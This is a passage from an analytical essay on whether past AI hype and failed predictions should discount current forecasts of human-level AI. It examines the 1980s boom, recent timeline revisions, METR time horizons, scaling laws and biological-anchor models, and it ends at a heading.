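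*Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, an August 2024 article in The Economist, extended his work. It found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement through a slump to wide adoption, as railways and the internet did, and estimated that six in ten of those that slumped never recovered. If both figures describe the same technologies, the fifth that recovered are four-tenths of those that slumped, so about half slumped at some point (0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5) and about 30% never recovered. Many of the rest, such as cloud computing and solar power, became widely used without a slump. A boom alone is therefore a poor guide to what will happen next.

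AI itself seemed to be entering a slump that summer. According to 404 Media's *Generative AI Hype Cycle Is Hitting Trough of Disillusionment*, Gartner's June report placed generative AI past the peak of its hype cycle. The Economist noted that 5.1% of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier in the year. Within months, new models had raised expectations again.

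Many businesses are still disappointed with AI. Gartner (2026) reports that only 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents, and expects companies to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027. A company may cancel a project because it costs too much or because nobody can supervise it properly, so these figures are weak evidence about how close human-level AI is.

### A boom with few dates

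The 1980s suggest that booms do not reliably produce short timelines. Muehlhauser quotes a history in which the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. One expert system, which helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 such systems in use and 500 in development. Yet Muehlhauser's collection contains only three forecasts of human-level AI from around that time, and all three were projections of computing power that had little to do with expert systems.

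Senior researchers openly worried about the excitement. At a 1984 panel discussion, the AI scientist Drew McDermott described "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years. He urged his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest. The term originated in this discussion, near the height of the boom. Even Minsky had doubts this time. *Fortune* reported that year that he and another researcher, Roger Schank, thought expert systems mostly used 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

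By Muehlhauser's reading of the histories, hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In the 1980s boom, few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility, partly because the early failures had made them cautious. The popular story that AI researchers make the same promise in every boom is therefore wrong about the 1980s. Only one earlier boom resembles the present one in this respect, and even near its end, most of the computer scientists in the 1972 poll expected human-level AI to take more than 20 years. The record therefore gives little support to a general rule about booms.

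The researchers of 1984 may have been cautious because they remembered being wrong, and few people now working on AI were adults in the 1960s. The field could therefore be repeating the optimism of its first boom rather than the caution of its second. This is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain why long-standing sceptics have shortened their timelines too. According to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation that follows AI closely, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun both used to think that AI able to replace a human worker was at least decades away, and both now think it is about ten years away. People known for resisting hype are less likely to have been swayed by it, although they may still be wrong.

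### The swings since late 2024

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours recorded an account of how AI timelines had recently changed. It begins with OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They were much better at mathematics and coding than earlier models, and enthusiasts hoped training on problems with checkable answers would improve their performance on messier work too. In early 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought something similar was likely in two or three years.

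The improvement people had hoped for mostly didn't appear in 2025. Models that had become far better at mathematics still struggled to book a flight. Analysts also estimated that more than two-thirds of the gains from reasoning had come from giving the models longer to think. Increasing thinking time from nothing to a minute was practical, but the world didn't have enough chips to spend a hundred minutes on ordinary questions. In response, people lengthened their timelines again.

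Within weeks of the recording, new coding models impressed so many people that 80,000 Hours had to add an update explaining why timelines were suddenly short. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates for an "Automated Coder" in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The table shows how several forecasters' median dates moved. The dates from Metaculus, a forecasting website, are for when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system.

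| Period | Forecaster and event | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| During 2025 | Metaculus: general AI | July 2031 | November 2033 |
| January–April 2026 | Kokotajlo: Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 |
| January–April 2026 | Lifland: Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 |
| August–November 2026 | Kokotajlo: superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | 2027 |

Even if the whole Metaculus change reflected a passing mood, it was only 28 months, so correcting for it would leave the forecast in the early 2030s. These swings are much too small to justify adding decades to forecasts.

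However, they can't show how the boom as a whole has affected forecasts. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI has moved decades earlier since 2018, and if excitement caused most of that change, his date could be far too early.

### Mood or evidence

80,000 Hours suspects that mood exaggerated the swings in both directions. It notes that an index combining many AI tests continued its recent upward trend in 2025 while people were losing confidence. It also suggests that models may have become useful enough for ordinary work in early 2026, which would make progress seem to speed up even if it hadn't.

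The reasons that Kokotajlo and colleagues gave in April were partly measurements and partly impressions. Their main measure is an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. New data led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model, Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. On this simple reckoning, which leaves out much of the team's model, his impression of Opus 4.6 accounts for about a third of his change of roughly a year and a half. Lifland's date moved slightly further, and the team reported no such change in his requirement.

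Probability theory offers a more general test. Someone who responds only to evidence can't predict the direction of their next revision, because a reason to expect shorter timelines next spring is already a reason to shorten them today. The total size of their revisions is also limited on average. If they start at 50% and revise by Bayes' rule until the answer is known, the squares of their revisions should add up, on average, to 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). A change of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, so six of them nearly reach that total. One forecaster might exceed it after an unusual run of news, but a large group that regularly exceeded it would be reacting to something other than evidence. The dates in the table can't be tested this way, because the test needs repeated probabilities for one event with one deadline.

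It also helps if forecasters say in advance what would surprise them. In August, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues then concluded from METR's report that AI was doing so. If the measurement is right, a result that unlikely should change a forecast considerably, whatever the public mood. The result is also a reason to trust the forecasting model less, and the team published several guesses about where the model had gone wrong.

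A revision against the prevailing mood would be even more convincing. According to 80,000 Hours, the team lengthened its timelines by one to two years after accounting for AI research getting harder as it advances. The correction was sensible, but it came when most people were becoming more pessimistic, and the team shortened its timelines in later revisions as most people became more optimistic. If it had lengthened them during the excitement of early 2026, mood would be a much poorer explanation for the change.

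### When optimism pays for progress

A crash in AI shares would not be a clean test of whether forecasters follow evidence or sentiment, because investment also affects how fast AI improves. According to The Economist, Victorian investors created a bubble in railway shares, and after the crash the companies used the money they had raised to build the track. Today's investment pays for chips, electricity and researchers, so optimism that attracts money can bring human-level AI closer. But the billions spent in the 1980s bought expert systems that did little to advance AI in general.

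Investment can't keep growing at its present rate for long. 80,000 Hours expects that by about 2032, AI will be using a huge share of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff, and that training the next model could cost $1 trillion or more. It expects progress to slow if human-level AI has not arrived by then.

Suppose the chance of human-level AI is 10% a year while investment keeps growing and 3% a year after a bust. The chance within ten years is 65% if growth continues throughout (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 41% if a bust comes after three years (1 − 0.9³ × 0.97⁷). Someone who thought the two cases equally likely should put the chance at 53%, 12 percentage points below the forecast that assumes continued growth. These rates are invented, but the possibility of a bust can justify a substantial discount even if the boom has not made forecasters too optimistic. A sceptic defending such a discount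 needs evidence about chip supply and investors' patience, which Minsky's missed date does not provide.

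## Whether today's forecasts rest on evidence earlier ones lacked

Believers in short timelines often answer premise 3 by saying that Good, Minsky and Simon had only hunches, while forecasters now have measurements. That is largely true, but a measurement can show that AI is improving quickly without showing when it will reach human level. It therefore matters what each measurement tracks and how people derive a date from it.

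### What the early forecasters had

When Minsky wrote "within a generation" in 1967, he noted that machines could already play games or learn to play them, handle abstract mathematical problems and deal with ordinary language (quoted in Muehlhauser). Such programs did exist, including one by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw that had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. Another, by Daniel Bobrow, solved school algebra problems stated in simple English.

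The early AI demonstrations worked because the problems were small enough to search. With ten options at each step, a three-step problem has 1,000 possible paths, but a ten-step problem has 10 billion. Success on short problems was therefore little evidence of when programs would solve longer ones, and nobody had measured how a program's ability grew with computing power or effort. Danny Hillis, who visited MIT's AI laboratory as a student in 1974, found it in "explosive growth". He recalled that by the time he joined it a few years later, the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that".

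Much of the early optimism rested on chess. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, young researchers believed that finding the essence of great chess would also reveal the core of human thought. Many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, which might have given them reason to doubt this. Others expected to learn within a matter of years how the human mind works, and then copy it.

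I. J. Good came closest to an explicit calculation. In 1962 he reasoned that the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine like a human baby would then cost many times more, and one like the baby Newton only slightly more than that. He put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten, and the date at 1978. Nobody had built the lizard-level machine his reasoning started from, so the figures were less scientific than they look.

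### From computation to loss

A language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text, a stage that developers call pretraining. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. (Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale.) In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computation:

*loss is proportional to computation^(−0.05)*

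On this curve, ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11% (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). Some of the trends in their paper held while the inputs grew more than ten-millionfold. Before paying to train a large model, a company could therefore train much smaller ones, fit the curve, and estimate how well the large one would predict text. Minsky had no comparable method. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that researchers can still use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

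But predicting text is only part of what makes a model useful. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The loss curve also has no point that marks human-level AI.

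OpenAI recently published its own loss figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that progress in prediction is key to understanding the advances in AI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined the figures for 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

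A forecaster who extended the new slope would get a very early date for almost anything. But LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research progress at once. If so, the sevenfold figure compares a period of stalled progress with a period of catching up, and neither rate is a good guide to 2027. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but thinks METR should have discussed it.

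Broader measures of OpenAI's progress don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis, offered on 5 December, that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use the extra text they write while working on a problem. Until the cause is known, I would put little weight on the sevenfold figure when estimating a date.

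### An index of many tests

A single test can't measure further improvement once the best models score nearly 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many tests. Its statistical model assigns each test a difficulty and each AI an ability, choosing the values that best explain all the scores together. Since the tests overlap, an old model and a new one can appear on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

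Researchers can use the index to see whether progress is speeding up over several years, but the answer depends on which abilities the tests cover. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures that consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Both suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

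*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a deeper objection, arguing that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same gain. Suppose four successive models score 100, 110, 120 and 130 on an index, and can do tasks of one, two, four and eight hours. Progress looks steady on the index but accelerating in hours. If task length keeps doubling, AI will manage 64-hour tasks after three more models, but if each new model adds four hours, it will take 14.

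METR compared several growth curves for its own measure, using AI models from 2019 to March 2025, and steady doubling fitted far better than growth by a constant amount. That is a decent reason to extend the doubling for a while, but it can't rule out a slowdown, because a curve that will later flatten looks much like steady doubling in its early stages.

### Time horizons

METR's time-horizon measure is popular partly because it is expressed in hours. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling it the "best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works.

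METR first pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. For some tasks it has to estimate the length instead. An AI then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, and the curve gives the AI's chance of success at any task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%.

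GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore could not reliably do every task shorter than its horizon.

METR's two-hour figure for GPT-5 does not mean that the model could replace someone for two hours of an ordinary working day. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people METR timed also lacked a regular employee's background knowledge, so they were more like new contractors.

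In January, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon, the length of task that AI models complete half the time, had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 130.8 days since 2023. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

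The latest horizon estimates are much less certain than the older ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 13 months of progress at the newest rate. METR had few tasks left that the model failed, and it had often guessed how long the longest tasks would take a person. It warned that estimates above 16 hours would be unreliable until it had harder tasks.

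Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem by reanalysing 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time measured while models were progressing from two-minute to 30-minute tasks would make later progress look easier than it is. The newest models are well past 30 minutes, so this is a better objection to the long-run trend than to the 3.6-month figure.

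### Working out a date

To turn a time horizon into a date, one needs a starting value, a doubling time and a target:

*date = starting date + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ starting value)*

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still to go. The starting value is the 80% horizon of 26.7 hours that Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives for 1 September 2026. This figure is an estimate converted from ECI scores, not a direct measurement. METR has found that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, so we can use the 3.6-month doubling time here. The target is one month of full-time work, or about 167 hours.

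The target is 6.25 times the starting value, or about 2.65 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes nine and a half months, which puts the date in June 2027.

Naam cites the 26.7-hour figure to dispute it. He calculates that it is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of the 80% horizon on its own research work, which puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes. The table starts from each value in turn, using the same start date for simplicity. Its last row assumes a slowdown I invented.

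| Doubling time | Starting from 26.7 hours | Starting from 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (newest) | June 2027 | July 2029 |
| 130.8 days (since 2023) | August 2027 | February 2030 |
| 196.5 days (whole record) | February 2028 | November 2031 |
| 12 months (invented) | April 2029 | May 2036 |

The three measured doubling times give dates within eight months of each other if AI starts near the target, but the dates spread over more than two years if it starts at 12 minutes. Raising the target from a month of work to a year, or about 2,000 hours, adds 3.6 doublings, which would take 13 months at the fastest rate in the table and three and a half years at the slowest.

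Every date in the table is within ten years, so ordinary measurement error alone is not enough reason to doubt that AI will reach this target soon. But the target is an 80% success rate on well-specified, month-long technical tasks, and nobody has shown that an AI with that ability would be human-level.

### Anthropic's faster pace

Extending a trend will give too late a date if AI is speeding up its own development. The best evidence that this is happening is METR's study of Anthropic, which prompted the AI Futures Project's move to 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR based its estimate of a doubled pace on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since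 October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Lorica notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, and METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the acceleration an illusion, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its competitors do.

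It also matters whether Anthropic made one large jump or is now making progress at a permanently faster rate, since a jump brings human-level AI closer only once. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump, at the model Mythos, with no other change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. That would still be a considerable acceleration, though smaller than METR's.

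The speed-up of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues took from METR's study is about what one gets by attributing 80% of the measured increase to AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). They then estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in several ways:

- Extending recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at judging what research to do, suggests a date before the end of 2027.
- Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated suggests late 2027.
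- Extending the speed-up that staff report from using AI suggests mid-2028, though the team warns that staff may be too bullish.
- The team's full model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7, gives a median of February 2027.

These dates agree within about a year and a half, but the methods share much of their evidence, most of it from one company. An error in that evidence could therefore skew several of the dates at once. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that compounding the acceleration would imply superintelligence within a year, but she calls this extrapolation naive.

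### New evidence in every generation

Simon announced in 1957 that there were "now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". Nobody could have said that twenty years earlier, so Simon, like today's forecasters, had new evidence, but he drew the wrong conclusions from it. A sceptic can fairly conclude that new evidence alone is no reason to trust a forecast.

The new evidence supports today's forecasts only if it could have exposed a mistake in them. A theorem-proving program showed that a machine could do something people had thought needed intelligence, but it gave no rate of progress to test against the next program. A scaling curve predicts the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet, and METR's doubling time implies how the next year's models should perform, so both can be tested. If AI had run into Simon's difficulty, in which methods that work on short problems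 fail on longer ones, time horizons should have stalled at some length, but they have grown from minutes to days.

Still, forecasting from measured trends isn't entirely new. Some forecasters in earlier decades extrapolated the growth of computing power (see the next section). They had good data on computers but much poorer data on what computers would need to match people.

### The first-step fallacy

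The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI research in the 1960s, when he compared it to alchemy. He saw a pattern of quick success on simple tasks followed by diminishing returns. In his account, the first-step fallacy assumes a continuous path from the first program to human-level AI, so that any improvement counts as progress along it. Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of the early years and guesses that he himself would have found it persuasive at the time.

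In 2021 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell restated the point in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, as the first of four fallacies she thought made people overconfident about AI. She repeated a joke by Dreyfus's brother Stuart that such reasoning was like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. She wrote that common sense was the obstacle people kept failing to foresee.

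Chess supports Dreyfus, because it shows that a measured trend can predict performance on a task very well and still be useless for predicting general intelligence. The playing strength of computers rose for decades, and in 1997 one beat the world champion. Someone who had extended the trend could have come close to the right year, but would have been badly wrong to expect the winner to have general intelligence.

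The best answer to Dreyfus and Mitchell is that AI has become more general. The chess computer could only play chess, but a single model today can write software, prove theorems and discuss a contract. METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields outside its main set of tasks, although AI's time horizon differs greatly between fields. This broad improvement makes it less likely that AI is on the wrong path.

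The trend doesn't prove that AI has every ability it needs. Lacking one that matters little in checkable tasks, such as judging which problem deserves attention, could hold AI back in most real jobs while barely affecting the trend. METR's November update included some tasks that require such abilities. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

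### Tests and real work

Epoch AI, which compiles the ECI, has produced some of the best evidence that scores on its index differ from performance on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, even though two of them were at the top of the ECI. Those two roughly tie on the index, but when Epoch's staff graded their work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

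The test covers one organisation's work, and a pass-or-fail standard can hide a lot of improvement. A model that rises from 40% to 82% still fails, and may be close to passing. Two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The result is strong evidence that human-level AI had not arrived by November 2026, but a single round of tests can't show how fast the gap is closing.

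OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes similarly uneven results inside a leading AI company. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the company's models.

This makes Naam's 12-minute figure harder to interpret than it appeared in the table. If agents complete nearly half of tasks that last several hours, yet drop below 80% on tasks longer than 12 minutes, length can't be the only reason they fail. Some short tasks may be vague or impossible. If 15% of a company's tasks were impossible for anyone, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall (0.80 ÷ 0.85). Naam answers the objection about impossible tasks, among others, in an addendum.

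A fixed gap between tests and real work would also only delay the date. A factor of 133 is about seven doublings, or 25 months at the newest rate. Naam's more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continued, the gap would keep widening, and the right-hand column of the table would need a longer doubling time than METR's. Five months of data from one company are too few to establish this, but I would most like to see this figure again in a year.

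### Choosing the threshold

None of these trends gives a date for human-level AI until someone chooses what level counts as human-level. Forecasters state their thresholds but choose them largely by judgement, as Kokotajlo did when he cut his requirement for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one. METR gives good reasons not to equate a long time horizon with the ability to do people's jobs. Most jobs involve other people, knowledge built up over time and results that no program can score.

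A sceptic who expects human-level AI in 2060 must believe either that the measured trends will soon slow sharply or that human-level AI requires much more than the ability to complete year-long technical tasks. No direct measurement supports either the second belief or the opposing view that this ability is enough.

The measurements therefore give good support to a forecast that AI will keep improving for some time at tasks like those in the tests, and much weaker support to any particular date for human-level AI. The old failures bear mostly on the step from such tasks to human-level AI. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that AI will manage year-long technical tasks within ten years, and a 55% chance that, if it does, human-level AI will also arrive within those ten years. Ignoring other routes, the chance of human-level AI by then is about 50%. If they lower the 55% to 40% because of the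 mistakes of Minsky's generation, the overall chance falls to 36%, about 14 percentage points lower. A sceptic who accepted the 90% would have to lower the 55% to about 22% to bring the overall chance down to 20%.

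## Forecasts from computing power compared with forecasts from intuition

A forecast from test results needs someone to choose the score that counts as human-level. Some forecasters have instead tried to calculate the target by estimating how much computing power a human-level machine would need. This method, called hardware extrapolation, is much older than the current AI boom. The main alternative is the intuition-based forecast, a date based on expert judgement with no stated model. If hardware extrapolation has clearly done better than intuition, Minsky's hunch is a poor reason to discount it.

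### From a retina to a date

The forecaster estimates how much computation human-level AI needs, projects how much will be available each year, and finds the year when supply meets the need. If a human-level machine needs a million times more computation than today's machines have, and supply grows tenfold a year, the wait is six years.

The first and hardest step in forecasting from computing power is estimating how much of it the brain has. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls three estimates he made. The first, in the early 1970s, used a cruder comparison than the later two and came to one trillion (10¹²) operations a second. In the 1980s he started from the retina, which was fairly well understood, and calculated that a computer would need about a billion operations a second to detect edges and motion as the retina does. Scaling up by the number of neurons in the whole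 brain gave him 10 trillion (10¹³). In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 100 trillion (10¹⁴).

Even one trillion operations a second struck Moravec's colleagues as horribly pessimistic. Their computers ran at about a million, and John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, thought that was enough and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. In 1961 Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. Muehlhauser, who quotes this, notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than a 704. Today's AI systems need far more computing power than any machine of the 1970s had, so on this question Moravec's calculation did better than the founders' intuition.

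### Right about computers, wrong about AI

Muehlhauser's collection contains three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolate from hardware trends. Shane Legg also reasoned largely from the growth of computing power when he gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. The table separates what each forecaster said about computers from what he said about AI.

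| Forecast | Computing power | Human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10¹² operations a second in about ten years, given an effort like the Apollo programme: nobody made the effort | About 1984, on the same condition: untested |
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10¹² in a supercomputer in about 20 years: right | About 2000, if AI researchers got such a machine: they did not |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030: right | The same years: open until 2030 |
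| Waltz, 1988 | Human-level hardware in 2017: right, if Moravec's estimates of the brain are | About 2037: open |
| Legg, 2011 | Continued exponential growth: right | 50% by 2028: open |

The forecasts about computers did well. Several supercomputers could do more than 10 trillion operations a second by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech reached that speed with 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. In 2020 Nvidia sold a $1,500 graphics card rated at about 36 trillion operations a second, although the operations chip makers count are not quite the same as Moravec's.

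The forecasts about AI have no successes yet, and Moravec kept moving his. Between 1974 and the mid-1980s, his date went from about 1984 to 2020 or 2030. Little of this change came from his new estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain, which was ten times larger. By his reckoning, the cost of transistors fell a hundredfold every decade, so the larger estimate adds only about five years. He had also stopped expecting a government to spend a few billion dollars and started waiting for a $10,000 computer, which adds about 27 years at the same rate. His forecast therefore depended mostly on who would pay for the machine, which he could not learn from studying the retina.

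A forecast based on computing power can be wrong about the computing power itself. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, written in the early 1990s, Kurzweil expected a personal computer built from artificial neurons to match the brain's 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2012. He assumed that the number of computing elements and the speed of each would both double every 18 months, which multiplies computing power by about 1,000 in seven and a half years. In 2020, eight years after his deadline, an Nvidia card was still more than 500 times too slow.

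Ray Solomonoff's 1985 forecast, *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, depended on progress in theory as well as computing power. He expected the hardware for a machine that matched humans in particular fields to cost about $100,000 by 2005. But he allowed up to 50 years for the general theory he thought the field needed, which made his range of dates very wide.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for Open Philanthropy, is the most thorough use of the method. Unlike Moravec, Cotra counted the computation needed for training, in which a modern AI system learns from data before it can do anything useful. According to *Hans Moravec*, a page that reproduces part of a review by Scott Alexander, Cotra estimated that a human-level program would need about 10¹⁶ operations a second to run, only about a thousand times Moravec's figure from the 1980s.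 Training it would take around 10³³ operations in total, which would occupy a machine of that speed for about three billion years.

Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train human-level AI, so Cotra estimated it using several biological comparisons, or anchors. Some were based on the computing power of the human brain, with different assumptions about how far ahead the AI would have to plan. Another was based on all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed over evolution. Cotra averaged the anchors, giving more weight to the more plausible ones, and compared the result with projections of "effective compute", which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. The median date for human-level AI was in the 2050s.

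Alexander looked back at the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026). By then most people in the debate expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and Cotra had already moved her forecast to 2040 in 2022. Alexander thinks the report was right that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and fairly close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. But its assumptions implied that effective compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, while a later estimate from Epoch AI's data is 10.7. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also puts recent growth at a factor of about ten a year.

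### One wrong growth rate

Roughly three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but by the later estimate their efficiency tripled each year. Much of the rest came from companies training their models for longer, which Cotra had ignored.

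Cotra had relied mainly on the OpenAI image-recognition result that Davidson's 2021 report also used, a halving of the computation needed every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for human-level AI, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow test but not yet on a machine that nobody has built. The argument was reasonable, but the adjustment should have been towards faster progress. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, such as matching an old image-recognition score, where researchers have already made the obvious gains. Cotra had acknowledged doing "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

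When a gap is large, small differences in the growth rate greatly change how long it takes to close. Alexander describes the gap in Cotra's model as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. The table shows how long it would take to close that gap at a constant rate. Its last column uses a gap of four orders of magnitude, which is Tom Davidson's best guess, in his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, for the gap between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them.

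| Assumption | Yearly growth | Twelve orders of magnitude | Four orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumptions | 3.6 times | 21.6 years | 7.2 years |
| Using the image-recognition rate without slowing it | 4.7 times | 18.0 years | 6.0 years |
| Correcting only the algorithms | 8.3 times | 13.1 years | 4.4 years |
| Using all the later estimates | 10.7 times | 11.7 years | 3.9 years |

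Counting from 2020, the first row gives about 2042 and the last about 2032. Correcting only the assumption about algorithms removes most of the difference. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because, in the model, growth in spending slows.

Davidson's 2023 model added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. John Crox recalculated it in 2025 with Epoch AI's newer figures and got 2030. Correcting the growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034, although Alexander presents the 2030 result as coming from that correction. The rest of the change came from Crox's assumption that the AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which greatly reduced the computation still needed for full automation. Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with data.

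Any such model relies heavily on judgement. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later forecast of the same kind, starts from an estimate that computer vision algorithms improve by a factor of about 2.5 a year. It then adjusts that rate for more general AI using a poll of Epoch AI's staff. Different judgements can move the forecast by decades. Daniel Kokotajlo replaced Cotra's training requirement with one he found reasonable, kept all her other figures, and got a median of about 2030. When forecasters in a 2022 tournament supplied their own figures for spending, prices and algorithms, the median moved to about 2090. The most aggressive of these forecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost about $70 million, although GPT-4 had probably cost around $50 million to train in 2022.

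### Yudkowsky's objection

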